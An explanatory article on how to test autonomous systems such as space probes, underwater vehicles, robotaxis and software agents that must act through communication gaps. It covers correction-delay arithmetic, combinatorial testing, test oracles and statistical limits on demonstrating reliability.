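# Testing autonomous systems that cannot be continuously supervised

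## Why gaps in communication change what testing must show

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions towards a task without a command for each step. Examples include space probes, underwater vehicles, driverless cars and software agents, which are programs, now mostly built on AI language models, that carry out long tasks on a computer. Most of these systems have an operator who watches, or can look in, and steps in when something goes wrong. But some must act for minutes, days or months while no operator can supervise them, so their builders have to decide beforehand whether to rely on them. Builders usually base that decision on testing, but test results are weaker evidence for these systems than for others, partly because a supervised machine's good record depends on its operator as well as the machine.

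*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes automated systems, which execute a fixed sequence of actions set by engineers, from autonomous systems, which use goals, skills and experience to work out how to carry out a task. Autonomy does not require AI. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and treats AI as one means of carrying it out. A vehicle that follows elaborate hand-written rules can therefore qualify as autonomous.

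Needing no commands is different from being unable to receive them. A robot vacuum cleaner works without commands, but its owner can switch it off at any moment if it shows a fault that testing missed. A remotely piloted drone needs commands but cannot receive them while its signal is jammed. A probe on the far side of Mars may not need commands, but it cannot receive them either, so nobody can intervene if testing missed a fault.

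Military testers classify these arrangements by the human's role. A person "in the loop" approves or rejects each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and intervenes only when necessary, and when people are "out of the loop", the machine decides alone. One machine can pass through all three in a single mission, so the Department of Defense wants testers to evaluate a system with and without its humans, to test the transitions, and to include cases where the system is designed to rely on a human intervention that never comes. A lost link creates this last case because it takes the operator out of the loop without anyone having decided to do so.

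### What a test consists of

Engineers usually test software by scenario. Pecheur describes the routine in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*. Engineers connect the software to a test harness, which supplies inputs and records outputs, and put it through a series of runs. Each run, or test case, pairs a sequence of inputs with the expected outputs, and a mismatch counts as an error. Input here means everything outside the system that affects its response, including the order and timing of what it receives.

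A test needs an oracle, the rule or person that determines whether a response was correct. An oracle is easy to write for a calculator, but much harder for a rover that has steered left around a boulder when the way to the right was shorter. Test results also hold only for stated operating conditions, the range of environments and tasks the designers intend the system to handle.

Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks whether the specification captures what people need. Pecheur describes verification as establishing that the software "does things right" and validation as establishing that it "does the right things". A delivery robot whose specification omits stairs can pass verification and then fall down them. If an operator is nearby, the fall is a nuisance that leads to a better specification, but if the robot is out of contact, the omission remains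 uncorrected until contact returns.

### Four ways to lose the operator

A communication gap is a period in which the operator cannot observe the system, cannot command it, or both. Four quite different things can cause one.

Distance is the most predictable cause of gaps in communication. A radio signal takes up to 20 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so the controllers of a Mars craft may be looking at a picture that is 20 minutes old, and their reply can take another 20 minutes to arrive. Designers know this delay in advance and can reproduce it in a test.

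Planets, the ground, deep water and adversaries' jammers also block signals, and a driverless car loses contact with its remote helpers when the local phone network fails. Engineers can compute when an orbiter will pass behind a planet, but not when someone will switch on a jammer or when a false signal will replace a true one. The Department of Defense lists false signals alongside disruption and denial.

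Underwater vehicles sometimes stay silent deliberately. On a military mission, a transmission would give away the vehicle's position. An acoustic communications array may also interfere with the vehicle's own sonar. During such a gap, the vehicle may still be able to receive commands even though the operator doesn't know what it is doing.

In the fourth case, the link works but nobody answers. A software agent that runs overnight may have a perfect connection to a person who is asleep. Overload has the same effect, as in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power failure darkened traffic signals across the city. Waymo designs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a taxi may also ask remote staff for confirmation. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the requests spiked,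 a backlog formed, and some of the resulting delays added to the congestion.

The same outage knocked out cellular networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) treated the episode as a warning about robotaxis that lose contact with their remote staff. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. The two explanations call for different tests. A tester can examine a lost network by cutting the link to one car, but examining a backlog requires hundreds of cars requesting help within the same few minutes. Waymo was explaining its own problems, but it gave a specific mechanism and adopted a remedy that fits it (giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can proceed more decisively). Both causes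 may have been at work, and a trial with one car at one dark junction and a full staff on call would have revealed neither.

Some gaps never end. NASA announced on 3 June 2026 that its MAVEN orbiter, 11 years into a mission planned for one, could not be recovered after months of attempts to restore contact (Williams, 2026, *NASA Bids Farewell to MAVEN Mars Mission in Public Teleconference*). MAVEN had also become a vital node of NASA's communications network at Mars (Bartels, 2026, *Mars orbiter MAVEN is lost, NASA confirms*). Losing contact with one machine can therefore make it harder to communicate with others.

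### What the operator was doing all along

A watching operator does several jobs that rarely appear in a specification. One is noticing that a situation is new. Pecheur's example is Apollo 13, whose crew and ground team improvised to bring a crippled spacecraft home. Nuclear plants and power grids are highly automated but also rely on people when something abnormal happens. More routinely, an operator gives incoming data what the Department of Defense calls a "sanity check". A person who sees an altitude reading of minus 300 metres, for example, would suspect the altimeter.

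Operators also interpret vague instructions. Military plans leave many assumptions unstated because planners can trust human readers to fill them in. The guidebook gives the example of a robot arm that must not contact objects but must grasp a tool. A human technician would not notice the contradiction, but for a machine, someone has to resolve it beforehand. Listing the objects that the arm must avoid is not enough, because an unlisted object may enter the workspace.

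An operator can also stop an error before it spreads. In an autonomous system, a delay or a miscalibrated sensor can corrupt the machine's picture of its surroundings and then the decisions based on that picture, with each step looking reasonable given the one before. In May 1999, after a year of extensive testing, NASA put software called Remote Agent in control of its Deep Space One probe. Within hours the software locked up because of a timing fault that had never appeared on the ground. The experiment still met all its objectives because controllers were there to stop it and restart it two days later.

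Without an operator, the machine must do these jobs or they go undone. Pecheur explains that the software in a conventional spacecraft consists mostly of sequences that human controllers activate, so engineers can attach a test harness to the command channel and exercise the sequences one at a time. Experts choose the response when a situation arises. An autonomous controller makes that choice on board, so its program must already contain, explicitly or implicitly, a response to whatever combination of events occurs. Software testing must therefore cover judgements that were previously left to experts.

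An operator's corrections can make a machine look much safer than it would be alone. Suppose a machine makes a dangerous mistake in one task out of 100, and a watching operator catches 19 of every 20 such mistakes. The supervised record would show one accident in 2,000 tasks. Without the operator, the same machine would have one in 100, 20 times the recorded rate. Testers can avoid overstating the machine's safety by counting every intervention as a possible failure, but only if someone logged the interventions and worked out what would have happened without them.

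Human operators are fallible. The Department of Defense observes that when a missile is incoming, an operator may have too little time to respond effectively, and may trust the system blindly or refuse to trust it at all. Operators also introduce faults. An autonomous system therefore need not match an ideal supervisor, but its testers must find out which of the supervisor's tasks were preventing harm.

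### How long a correction takes

The correction delay is the time from a wrong action to the arrival of a human correction. Suppose a machine makes contact with its operators every *T* hours, a signal takes time *d* to travel one way, and the operators need time *h* to understand the problem and choose a remedy. A fault that occurs at a random moment waits between zero and *T* hours for the next contact, or *T*/2 on average. The report then takes *d* to arrive, the people take *h*, and the command takes *d* to return:

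average correction delay = *T*/2 + 2*d* + *h*

longest correction delay = *T* + 2*d* + *h*

Suppose a Mars craft has one contact a day, a signal delay of 20 minutes each way and a decision time of two hours. The average time from an event on the craft to the arrival of a response from Earth is then 12 hours + 40 minutes + 2 hours, or about 14.7 hours, and the longest is about 26.7 hours. Most of that time is spent waiting for the next contact, and only 40 minutes comes from signal travel, the better-known obstacle to controlling a craft at Mars.

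These figures assume the craft can still receive the answer when it arrives. If each contact lasts only a few minutes, the answer has to wait for the next one, which raises the average delay to 3*T*/2, or 36 hours, and the longest to 2*T*, or 48 hours.

Whether 14.7 hours is long depends on what can happen in the meantime. NASA (2012), in a draft handbook on fault management, calls the relevant quantity the time to criticality: the time that the effects of a failure take to reach the point where they irrevocably compromise one of the system's objectives. Call it *C*. A gap matters only if harm can become irreversible before the correction arrives, that is, if *C* is shorter than the correction delay. For a fault at a random moment, the chance that help comes in time is (*C* − 2*d* − *h*)/*T*, with a floor of zero and a ceiling of one. In the daily-contact example, with the craft still listening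 when the answer comes:

| Time to criticality | Chance that a correction arrives in time |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0% |
| 12 hours | 39% |
| 24 hours | 89% |
| 3 days | 100% |

In the first row, people cannot correct even a fault that occurs at the moment of contact, because exchanging signals and making a decision alone take 2.7 hours. In the last row, the gap may lead to lost working time but not to the loss of the craft. Even with a perfect link, a fast machine can fail too quickly for a remote operator to help. A car about to hit something has a time to criticality of a second or two, which is too short for any remote operator to reliably diagnose the problem and reply.

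The formula also assumes that *h* is constant and that the fault doesn't affect the link, and both assumptions can fail. What happened in San Francisco suggests that *h* can rise when many cars need help at the same time. If 20 staff each take a minute per request, a lone car gets its answer in a minute, but if 400 cars send requests at once, the last waits 20 minutes.

The loss of Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA orbiter, shows the second assumption failing. In June 2006 its operators tried to correct a tiny mismatch that an earlier update had left between the memories of its two redundant control systems. They sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses and corrupted two separate settings. The errors caused no trouble until 2 November, when a command to move the solar panels drove one of them against its stop. The on-board fault protection wrongly registered a jammed panel and turned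 the craft to a contingency orientation that exposed a battery to the sun. The battery overheated, the power software wrongly treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut the charge short, and the remaining battery could not carry the load. Both batteries were flat, probably within 12 hours, according to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007).

By the arithmetic above, the operators should have had time to step in. The next scheduled contact came about two hours after the alarms. With contacts every two hours, and the same signal delay and decision time as before, a correction would have taken at most 4.7 hours. But the error that put the craft in danger had also corrupted the other setting, which pointed the main antenna away from Earth. The craft could not report the problem, so the correction delay became infinite. Its last transmission had shown no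 sign of immediate danger.

The on-board safety response was also at fault because, as NASA's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* explains, it did not include making sure that the new orientation was thermally safe. Software that carried out this response as specified could have passed verification, because the gap was in the specification. To expose that gap, a test would have had to combine the corrupted memory, the contingency orientation and the loss of antenna contact, and run long enough for the batteries to drain.

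Anyone claiming that a system can safely operate without supervision has to specify the operating conditions, the longest gap in communication, which harms count as irreversible and how quickly each can develop. The claim must also cover faults that cause or prolong the gap. Testers then need to determine what evidence, gathered before contact is given up, would justify relying on the system's responses within those limits.

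## What "every input" includes, and why it cannot be tested in full

The most direct way to check whether a system responds correctly to every input is to try every input. For a machine that acts over hours or days, that means trying every possible history, because its response depends on earlier events as well as the latest sensor reading.

The past acts through the system's state, which is whatever the system carries over, such as memory, plans and beliefs about its surroundings. At each step, the state *s* and the newly arriving information *x* together determine what the system does and what it carries forward:

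action = *f*(*s*, *x*)

next state = *g*(*s*, *x*)

Each state depends on the one before it, so the action at step *k* depends on the starting state and the sequence of readings from steps 1 to *k*. If *m* different readings are possible at each step, there are *m*^*k* possible histories before that action. A test that presents one reading to a freshly started system checks only one history.

An underwater vehicle whose battery reads 40% should respond differently depending on where it has been. If it has spent six hours heading away from its ship, it has used 60% of its charge and no longer has enough to return the same way. If it has spent those hours circling near the ship, it can safely carry on. A trial close to the ship is therefore no evidence of what the vehicle would do far out. The order of inputs also matters, because a vehicle that receives "survey the harbour" and then "cancel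 all surveys" should stay where it is, but if a delay reverses the two messages, it may set off.

The behavior of systems that learn in operation depends even more on their past. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids brown surfaces. It may now turn back from a brown track that it crossed without trouble during testing, so the earlier test result no longer applies because the system has changed.

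### Counting the cases

The same guidebook lists ten weather factors: temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, illumination, wind, currents, sun angle and visibility. If a tester divides each into only five levels, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. A communication link that can be up or down at each of 30 steps has 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible patterns of contact. Any weather combination can occur with any contact pattern, so there are about 10^16 cases in total. A simulator running 1,000 cases a second would take about 330,000 years to finish.

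More hardware doesn't solve the problem. A million such simulators would finish in about four months, but adding 20 steps of link history would multiply the cases by a million, and the run would again take 330,000 years. The original 10^16 cases also include only constant weather. If all ten factors could change at each of the 30 steps, there would be 5^300 weather histories, or about 5 × 10^209. Most of those are physically impossible, since the temperature doesn't jump between extremes every minute. But even if a tester could discard 99.99% of just those original cases as impossible, a trillion would remain.

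The Department of Defense estimates that a system may encounter "billions to trillions" of possible conditions and scenarios. This estimate leaves out the internal states the system could be in when it encounters them. At 1,000 tests a second, a billion cases take 12 days and a trillion take 32 years. The guidebook describes simulations on high-performance computers that examine a system over trillions of scenarios, but it also warns that methods able to cover so many cases rely on simplifying assumptions that make them less accurate. The most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to repeat on that scale.

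Any such count also depends on a list of factors that somebody wrote. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) emphasises the "unknown unknowns" that designers neither anticipate nor understand when they build a system. A factor missing from the list has no levels and no tests, so completing every test on the list would provide no evidence about it.

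### Why commanded software is easier to test

The number of possible inputs is only part of the difficulty. Pecheur gives three reasons why autonomous software is harder to test than software that waits for commands.

An autonomous system uses its sensor readings to choose its actions on board, so a tester cannot easily put it in a chosen situation. A rover that picks its own route determines what its cameras will see next, so the tester can't fix the later inputs without knowing the rover's earlier choices. To test how the rover decides in a particular situation at step 40, the tester has to find 39 steps that lead to that situation, and a small change to the software may send the rover somewhere else.

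The program must also include the responses that ground controllers would otherwise choose, and these can depend on the system's configuration and, if it adapts, on its history. Pecheur observes that the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the system, so a set of tests covers only a very small portion of them.

Pecheur's remaining reason is concurrency. Several parts of an autonomous controller run at the same time, and small differences in scheduling change the order in which their steps interleave. A passed test therefore doesn't guarantee a correct response even to the same input. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. If one of those orders made the system lock up and all were equally likely, a tester who repeated the same scenario 1,000 times would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing the fault. Real schedulers don't produce every order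 equally often, and an order that never arises in the laboratory may arise in use, as it did with the timing fault that stopped Remote Agent in flight.

### Sampling instead of trying everything

A huge number of cases does not by itself prevent testers from learning a lot. Pollsters estimate the views of 100 million voters by asking a thousand, and their precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of voters. Testers could likewise draw a random sample from the 10^16 cases.

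Sampling fails as well, according to *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government. The paper argues that the relevant distributions are probably unknown for autonomous systems, "even in the absence of an adversary". To draw a representative sample, a tester would need the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use.

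An error in the profile can make a system look far safer than it is. Suppose a vehicle fails once in 10,000 tasks in clear air and once in 50 in fog. A tester who believes that fog affects one task in 1,000 draws cases in that proportion and estimates about 1.2 failures per 10,000 tasks. If fog affects one task in 20, the true rate is about 11 per 10,000, roughly nine times as high. More tests drawn in the same proportion would make the estimate more precise but leave it near 1.2.

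How much is known about the profile varies from one system to another. The operator of a taxi fleet with years of records from one city can measure how often its cars meet rain, roadworks or dark traffic signals. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) suggests estimating the profile from service data and conversations with stakeholders. Where doubt remains, testers can use several profiles. Ashmore expects this to increase the number of tests, but not to an impractical level.

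Testers don't need to know how often each kind of situation occurs if they measure the failure rate in each kind separately. If the rate is below some limit in every kind, it is below that limit overall, however common each kind is. In the fog example, separate testing would have revealed the one-in-50 failure rate even if the tester had no idea how common fog was. But running 1,000 tests in each of the 9,765,625 weather combinations would take 113 days at the earlier speed.

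This method still requires a complete list of the kinds of situation, and a realistic selection of cases within each. Long communication gaps make both hard to obtain. Most service records come from supervised operation. When a person takes over at the first sign of trouble, the records don't include the situations that the machine would have reached alone. A new version of the software may also make different choices and so lead the machine into different situations.

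People also change how they use machines. According to the Department of Defense, the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was built to destroy static targets such as buildings, but its users later devised ways to hit moving vehicles. Someone jamming a system can also choose the conditions in which it performs worst. Sparrow and colleagues' premise is therefore too broad for a machine with a long record of unsupervised work in a stable setting, but it fits a machine about to work unsupervised for a long period for the first time.

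### Three meanings of coverage

Testers often report coverage, the share of relevant situations their tests exercise. The figure means little unless they state what they counted. Code coverage measures how much of the program ran during the tests. Coverage of operating conditions counts combinations of factors such as weather, terrain and traffic. Coverage of decisions counts the choices the system may have to make, given its beliefs and goals.

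Suppose a drone's only rule is to fly home if its battery falls below 30% and otherwise continue. A tester tries it at 80% and at 20%, both times 1 km from base in still air, and it responds correctly. The two tests run every line and both branches of the program, so code coverage is 100%. But if wind and distance have five levels each, the tests have covered one of 25 combinations of wind and distance, or 4%.

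Now suppose the drone uses 5% of its charge per kilometre in still air and 10% against a strong wind. When its battery reaches 30%, it can get home from 6 km away in still air but from only 3 km away against the wind. If it is 5 km away and flying against the wind, it follows its rule and comes down 2 km short of home. It needed to choose between flying home and landing at once, but the program has no code for that choice and no test covered it. Code coverage was still 100% because it measures only how much of the existing code the tests run.

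For this reason, *Autonomous Systems Assurance* (2016), a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls structural and statistical coverage measures "terribly inadequate" for many of the challenges of autonomy and says that measures of the input space are needed. Code coverage is almost meaningless for neural networks. A typical image classifier performs the same sequence of arithmetic on every picture, so a single photograph can run all of its code. Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak therefore ruled out structural coverage for neural networks in a presentation for the US nuclear regulator.

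Testing a system under many conditions can also miss a bad decision. In another example from the Department of Defense, a vision component has learned to order a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red. A tester could show it stop signs in every kind of weather, and the vehicle would stop correctly each time, even though it was recognising only the colour. Only a red object that is not a stop sign would expose the fault. Sparrow and colleagues therefore want testers to explore a system's "decision envelope" as well as the physical limits of its performance. They also want instruments inside the system that show whether an error arose in perceiving the situation, reasoning about it or choosing an action.

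### When a few factors are enough

Most of the 10^16 cases, however, are near-duplicates. A system that behaves correctly at 1,000 metres will almost certainly do so at 1,001 metres, so testers group values into classes that they expect to produce the same behaviour. Many faults also depend on only a few factors. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, a fault that any test with those two settings exposes.

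Combinatorial testing, or *t*-way testing, exploits this. Testers try every combination of values for every set of *t* factors, rather than every combination of all the factors. Three on-off switches have eight possible combinations, but four tests (off-off-off, off-on-on, on-off-on and on-on-off) cover all four joint settings of any two switches. A set of tests with this property is called a covering array.

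The number of tests saved grows quickly because each test covers many groups of factors at once. With ten on-off options, exhaustive testing takes 1,024 tests, but *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) covers every combination of settings for any three options with 13. In general, the number of tests grows in proportion to *v*^*t* × log *n*, where *n* is the number of factors, *v* is the number of values each can take, and *t* is the number of factors in each group (three in this example). Adding factors therefore requires far fewer extra tests than adding values or raising *t*.

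Covering every combination of levels for any four of the ten weather factors, each with five levels, takes at least 5^4, or 625, tests. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo expected real arrays to need up to two or three times the minimum, or up to about 1,900 tests here. By the same estimate, covering every combination for any six factors takes at most about 47,000 tests, which would take 47 seconds to run at 1,000 tests a second.

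How large *t* must be is a question for data. Researchers at NIST and elsewhere examined known faults in six kinds of software and counted how many factors had to coincide to trigger each one. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give the share of failures that needed no more than a given number:

| Factors needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security | Aircraft collision avoidance |
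|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% | not reported |
| Up to 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% | 53% |
| Up to 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% | 74% |
| Up to 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| Up to 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers planted the faults in the collision-avoidance software, while the others occurred naturally. No failure took more than six factors to trigger. This may be because decisions in programs rarely depend on many variables at once. Of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 98% no more than three. Because of such results, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", though it adds "within reason" and does not guarantee that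 such testing will find every defect.

These data are biased towards simple faults. Only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls contained enough information to count the factors, and a fault with a complicated trigger is harder to reproduce and describe. The sample also contains only faults that somebody found. However, if simple faults disappeared early, failures in products already in use should be more complicated than those in software under development. The medical devices were in use, and 97% of their failures needed only one or two factors.

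Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo stated a more serious limit when they first made the claim. Testing all small combinations is equivalent to exhaustive testing only if behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events and each variable has a small set of discrete values. The behaviour of autonomous systems often does depend on such sequences. The 2004 paper also reports an early trial on Remote Agent's planning software. Testing all pairs of values found more than 80% of the faults that affected whether the planner found a plan and whether the plan was correct, but only about half of the faults in the planner's engine and interfaces.

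A communication link that is up or down at each of 30 steps has 1.07 billion possible patterns. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei note that 33 tests cover every three-way combination of 34 on-off settings, so at most 33 are needed to cover every three-way combination of the link's 30 steps. But a fault that appears only after the link has been down for 20 consecutive steps, for example because a battery drains or a memory fills up, depends on 20 settings at once. If the 33 patterns resemble random ones, the chance that any of them contains such a long gap is about one in 5,000.

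A tester who suspects the problem can fix it by making "length of the longest silence" a separate factor with five levels, from short to very long. The fault then depends on one factor, and a handful of tests will reveal it. The effectiveness of combinatorial testing therefore depends heavily on which factors the tester chooses. The chain of events that destroyed Mars Global Surveyor involved only a few factors, well within the six-factor rule, but a covering array would have included it only if somebody had listed corrupted antenna settings and a badly chosen safety orientation among the factors.

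### Whether the rule holds for learned components

The explanation based on branching conditions does not apply to a neural network, which computes its output from thousands of numbers without checking named variables one by one. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether few-factor testing works on neural networks, and the results so far are mixed.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four models that answer questions about pictures. They altered the pictures in 20 ways (five kinds of change, such as blur or noise, at four strengths) and the questions in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors, and tried all 400 picture-question pairings. Of the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes, they got 26–29% wrong under at least one pairing. In one case, a slight blur alone and a few misread characters alone each left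 the answer as "black", but the two together changed it to "brown".

The percentage sounds alarming partly because each question had 400 chances to fail. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers were wrong, so an affected question failed on average in no more than about nine of its 400 pairings. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang repeated them, so they were not random noise. Testers usually look for failures at maximum strength, but 11–14% of the questions that passed all 25 pairings there failed at some milder setting. A tester who assumes that passing the worst case covers the easier ones would have accepted those questions.

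Covering arrays performed poorly here. When Wan and Wang treated the kind and strength of each change as four separate factors, 25 tests covered every pair of values but found only 53–57% of the vulnerable questions. Testing the strongest changes first found 65–68% with the same number of tests, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. The last result suggests that testers of learned components gain more from knowing where similar systems fail than from covering combinations evenly. The Qwen models are small, and stronger ones may fail less often, but size alone is no reason to expect failures to follow a simple rule.

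In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested image and language classifiers under one or two simultaneous changes and trained a second model to predict their accuracy under three or four. Across five tasks, the error in predicted average accuracy was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the classifiers.

The two findings are compatible because average accuracy can change smoothly as conditions combine, even while the particular pictures that fail change unpredictably. The average may be enough for comparing two designs, but someone about to leave a machine alone needs to know about individual failures. If the acceptable failure rate is one in 10,000, an error of several percentage points in the average is hundreds of times larger than that rate.

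A covering array is also a poor tool for estimating that average, because it deliberately includes rare combinations as well as common ones. This may explain a result in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024), where two-, three- and four-way testing of an object detector failed to reproduce the developer's quality figures. The mismatch is a reason not to treat a pass rate from such tests as a measure of reliability, but it doesn't show how well the tests find faults. In *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (2024), NIST researchers Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues claim only that combinatorial methods "can add confidence" in autonomous systems. That claim is much weaker than "effectively exhaustive", and it fits the evidence on learned components better.

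### Where trying everything does work

Some software is small enough to test completely. Ashmore describes an automated test environment for a control algorithm already in service. It ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, and Ashmore calculated that within 24 hours a 32-core computer could test every combination of inputs to a function that takes three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags. Such a function has 2^27, or about 134 million, combinations, which would take less than four hours at that speed.

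Test time grows quickly with the size of the input. A fourth 8-bit integer would extend the run to 39 days, and a function of two 32-bit numbers would take about 57 million years. The function must also have no memory of earlier inputs, or the tester has to cover every possible input history. Anti-lock brakes suit conventional testing because, as Sparrow and colleagues point out, they work by comparing an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold.

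Designers can sometimes deliberately create a set of inputs small enough to test in full. For example, monitoring software might have to request a safe shutdown for only a few million possible inputs. Ashmore proposes testing all of them, which would show that the monitor never fails to request a shutdown when it should. The far larger set of inputs that require no shutdown would remain untested, so the monitor might still request one needlessly. If the machine is out of contact, a needless shutdown can end its mission, just as a missed one can.

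### Deciding which responses are correct

In Ashmore's trial, the test oracle took up most of the computing time. Without it, the software under test could process about a million cases a second on each core. The oracle was an executable formal specification, which few autonomous systems have. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call the lack of known correct results the "most glaring" problem in testing, since 1,000 test inputs are of little use if the tester doesn't know what the system should do with them.

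Testers have partial substitutes for knowing the correct answer. They can check whether the program crashes, which takes little effort but misses every wrong action that doesn't cause a crash. They can write assertions into the code, such as "the planned speed never exceeds the limit", and have the computer check them during every test. In one application to smart cards, this method found 80–90% of errors. For learned components, testers often check consistency instead. For example, a slight blur should not change what the system detects in a picture. Consistency tests need no new answer for each altered picture, but they work only for changes that should make no difference, so they don't help testers decide what a vehicle should do when fog calls for a different action.

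People can't judge as many tests as simulation can produce. At one minute a case, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to judge a million tests. Automated judges are faster but also make mistakes. If a system fails once in 100,000 cases and the judge wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000, a million tests would produce about ten real failures among 1,000 false ones. Wan and Wang used a language model to judge the answers that simple matching could not settle. When they re-examined the most fragile recorded failures, they could support only 80–89% of them.

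Often nobody has written down the correct response. Leahy and colleagues observe that people expect a human decision-maker to do something "reasonable", but find it very hard to turn that expectation into requirements. They describe a vehicle whose brakes have weakened. It could brake earlier, stop altogether, or continue only in less hazardous conditions. Detecting the weakness is much easier than choosing among these options, and the best choice depends on where the vehicle is, what it is carrying and who is nearby.

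Two competent engineers may disagree about whether a rover that has heard nothing for three days should wait, retrace its route or carry on with its last instructions. Until they agree, a simulation can show what the rover does, but nobody can mark the result as a pass or a failure. Somebody therefore has to settle such questions before a long communication gap.

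## What a run of tests without failure can prove

If the engineers have settled what counts as a correct response and the system then passes all of 10,000 tests, the results directly support only the claim that it rarely fails in use. People often confuse this with the stronger claim that it never fails within its operating conditions.

If one case in 100 caused a failure, the chance of passing 10,000 randomly drawn tests would be 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^-44, so a clean run rules out a failure rate that high. But if only one of the 10^16 cases counted earlier caused a failure, the system would almost certainly pass every test, and a tester couldn't distinguish it from a flawless system by the results.

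Even a modest claim about reliability needs the right kind of test. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that engineers can remove their causes, from acceptance testing, which assesses how reliable a system will be in use. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, where an instructor keeps returning to the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to a driving examination. Covering arrays suit debug testing, and Zhao also places benchmarks of deliberately hard tasks closer to it than to acceptance testing. To estimate a failure rate from such cases, the tester has to reweight the results to match the operational profile.

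### The 3/n bound

Let *p* be the chance that the system fails on a case drawn at random from its operational profile. If a tester draws *n* independent cases, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester can rule out any value of *p* that would have made a clean run very unlikely, say with a chance of 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the clean run rules out failure rates above about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*. If one of the *n* tests fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

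*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that "95% confidence" in an upper bound on the failure rate means that if the rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The probability that the rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the tests.

The same arithmetic works for hours of operation. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) applies it to the reliability levels in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. The most demanding level for a continuously running safety function requires less than one failure per 10^8 hours. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes 3 × 10^8 failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

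### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aircraft regulators ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this demand is not extravagant. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the 3/*n* bound, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is 342,000 years of testing on one machine or 342 years on 1,000 machines.

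*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by calculating how long a tester would expect to wait for a single failure. It uses a stricter requirement, a 10^-9 chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10^10 hours. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. Such equipment is so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

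The wait is shorter for a system that handles few inputs, provided that a computer can test each one quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected waits are:

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time until one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
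| 1 per month | 16 days |

A probe that revises its plan only once a day may still be impractical to test to an extreme standard. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually do more computing per input, and that checking each answer can take longer than producing it. Each daily plan also depends on everything the probe has observed since the previous one, so a realistic test would take far longer than a tenth of a second.

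Testing can still take impractically long when developers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

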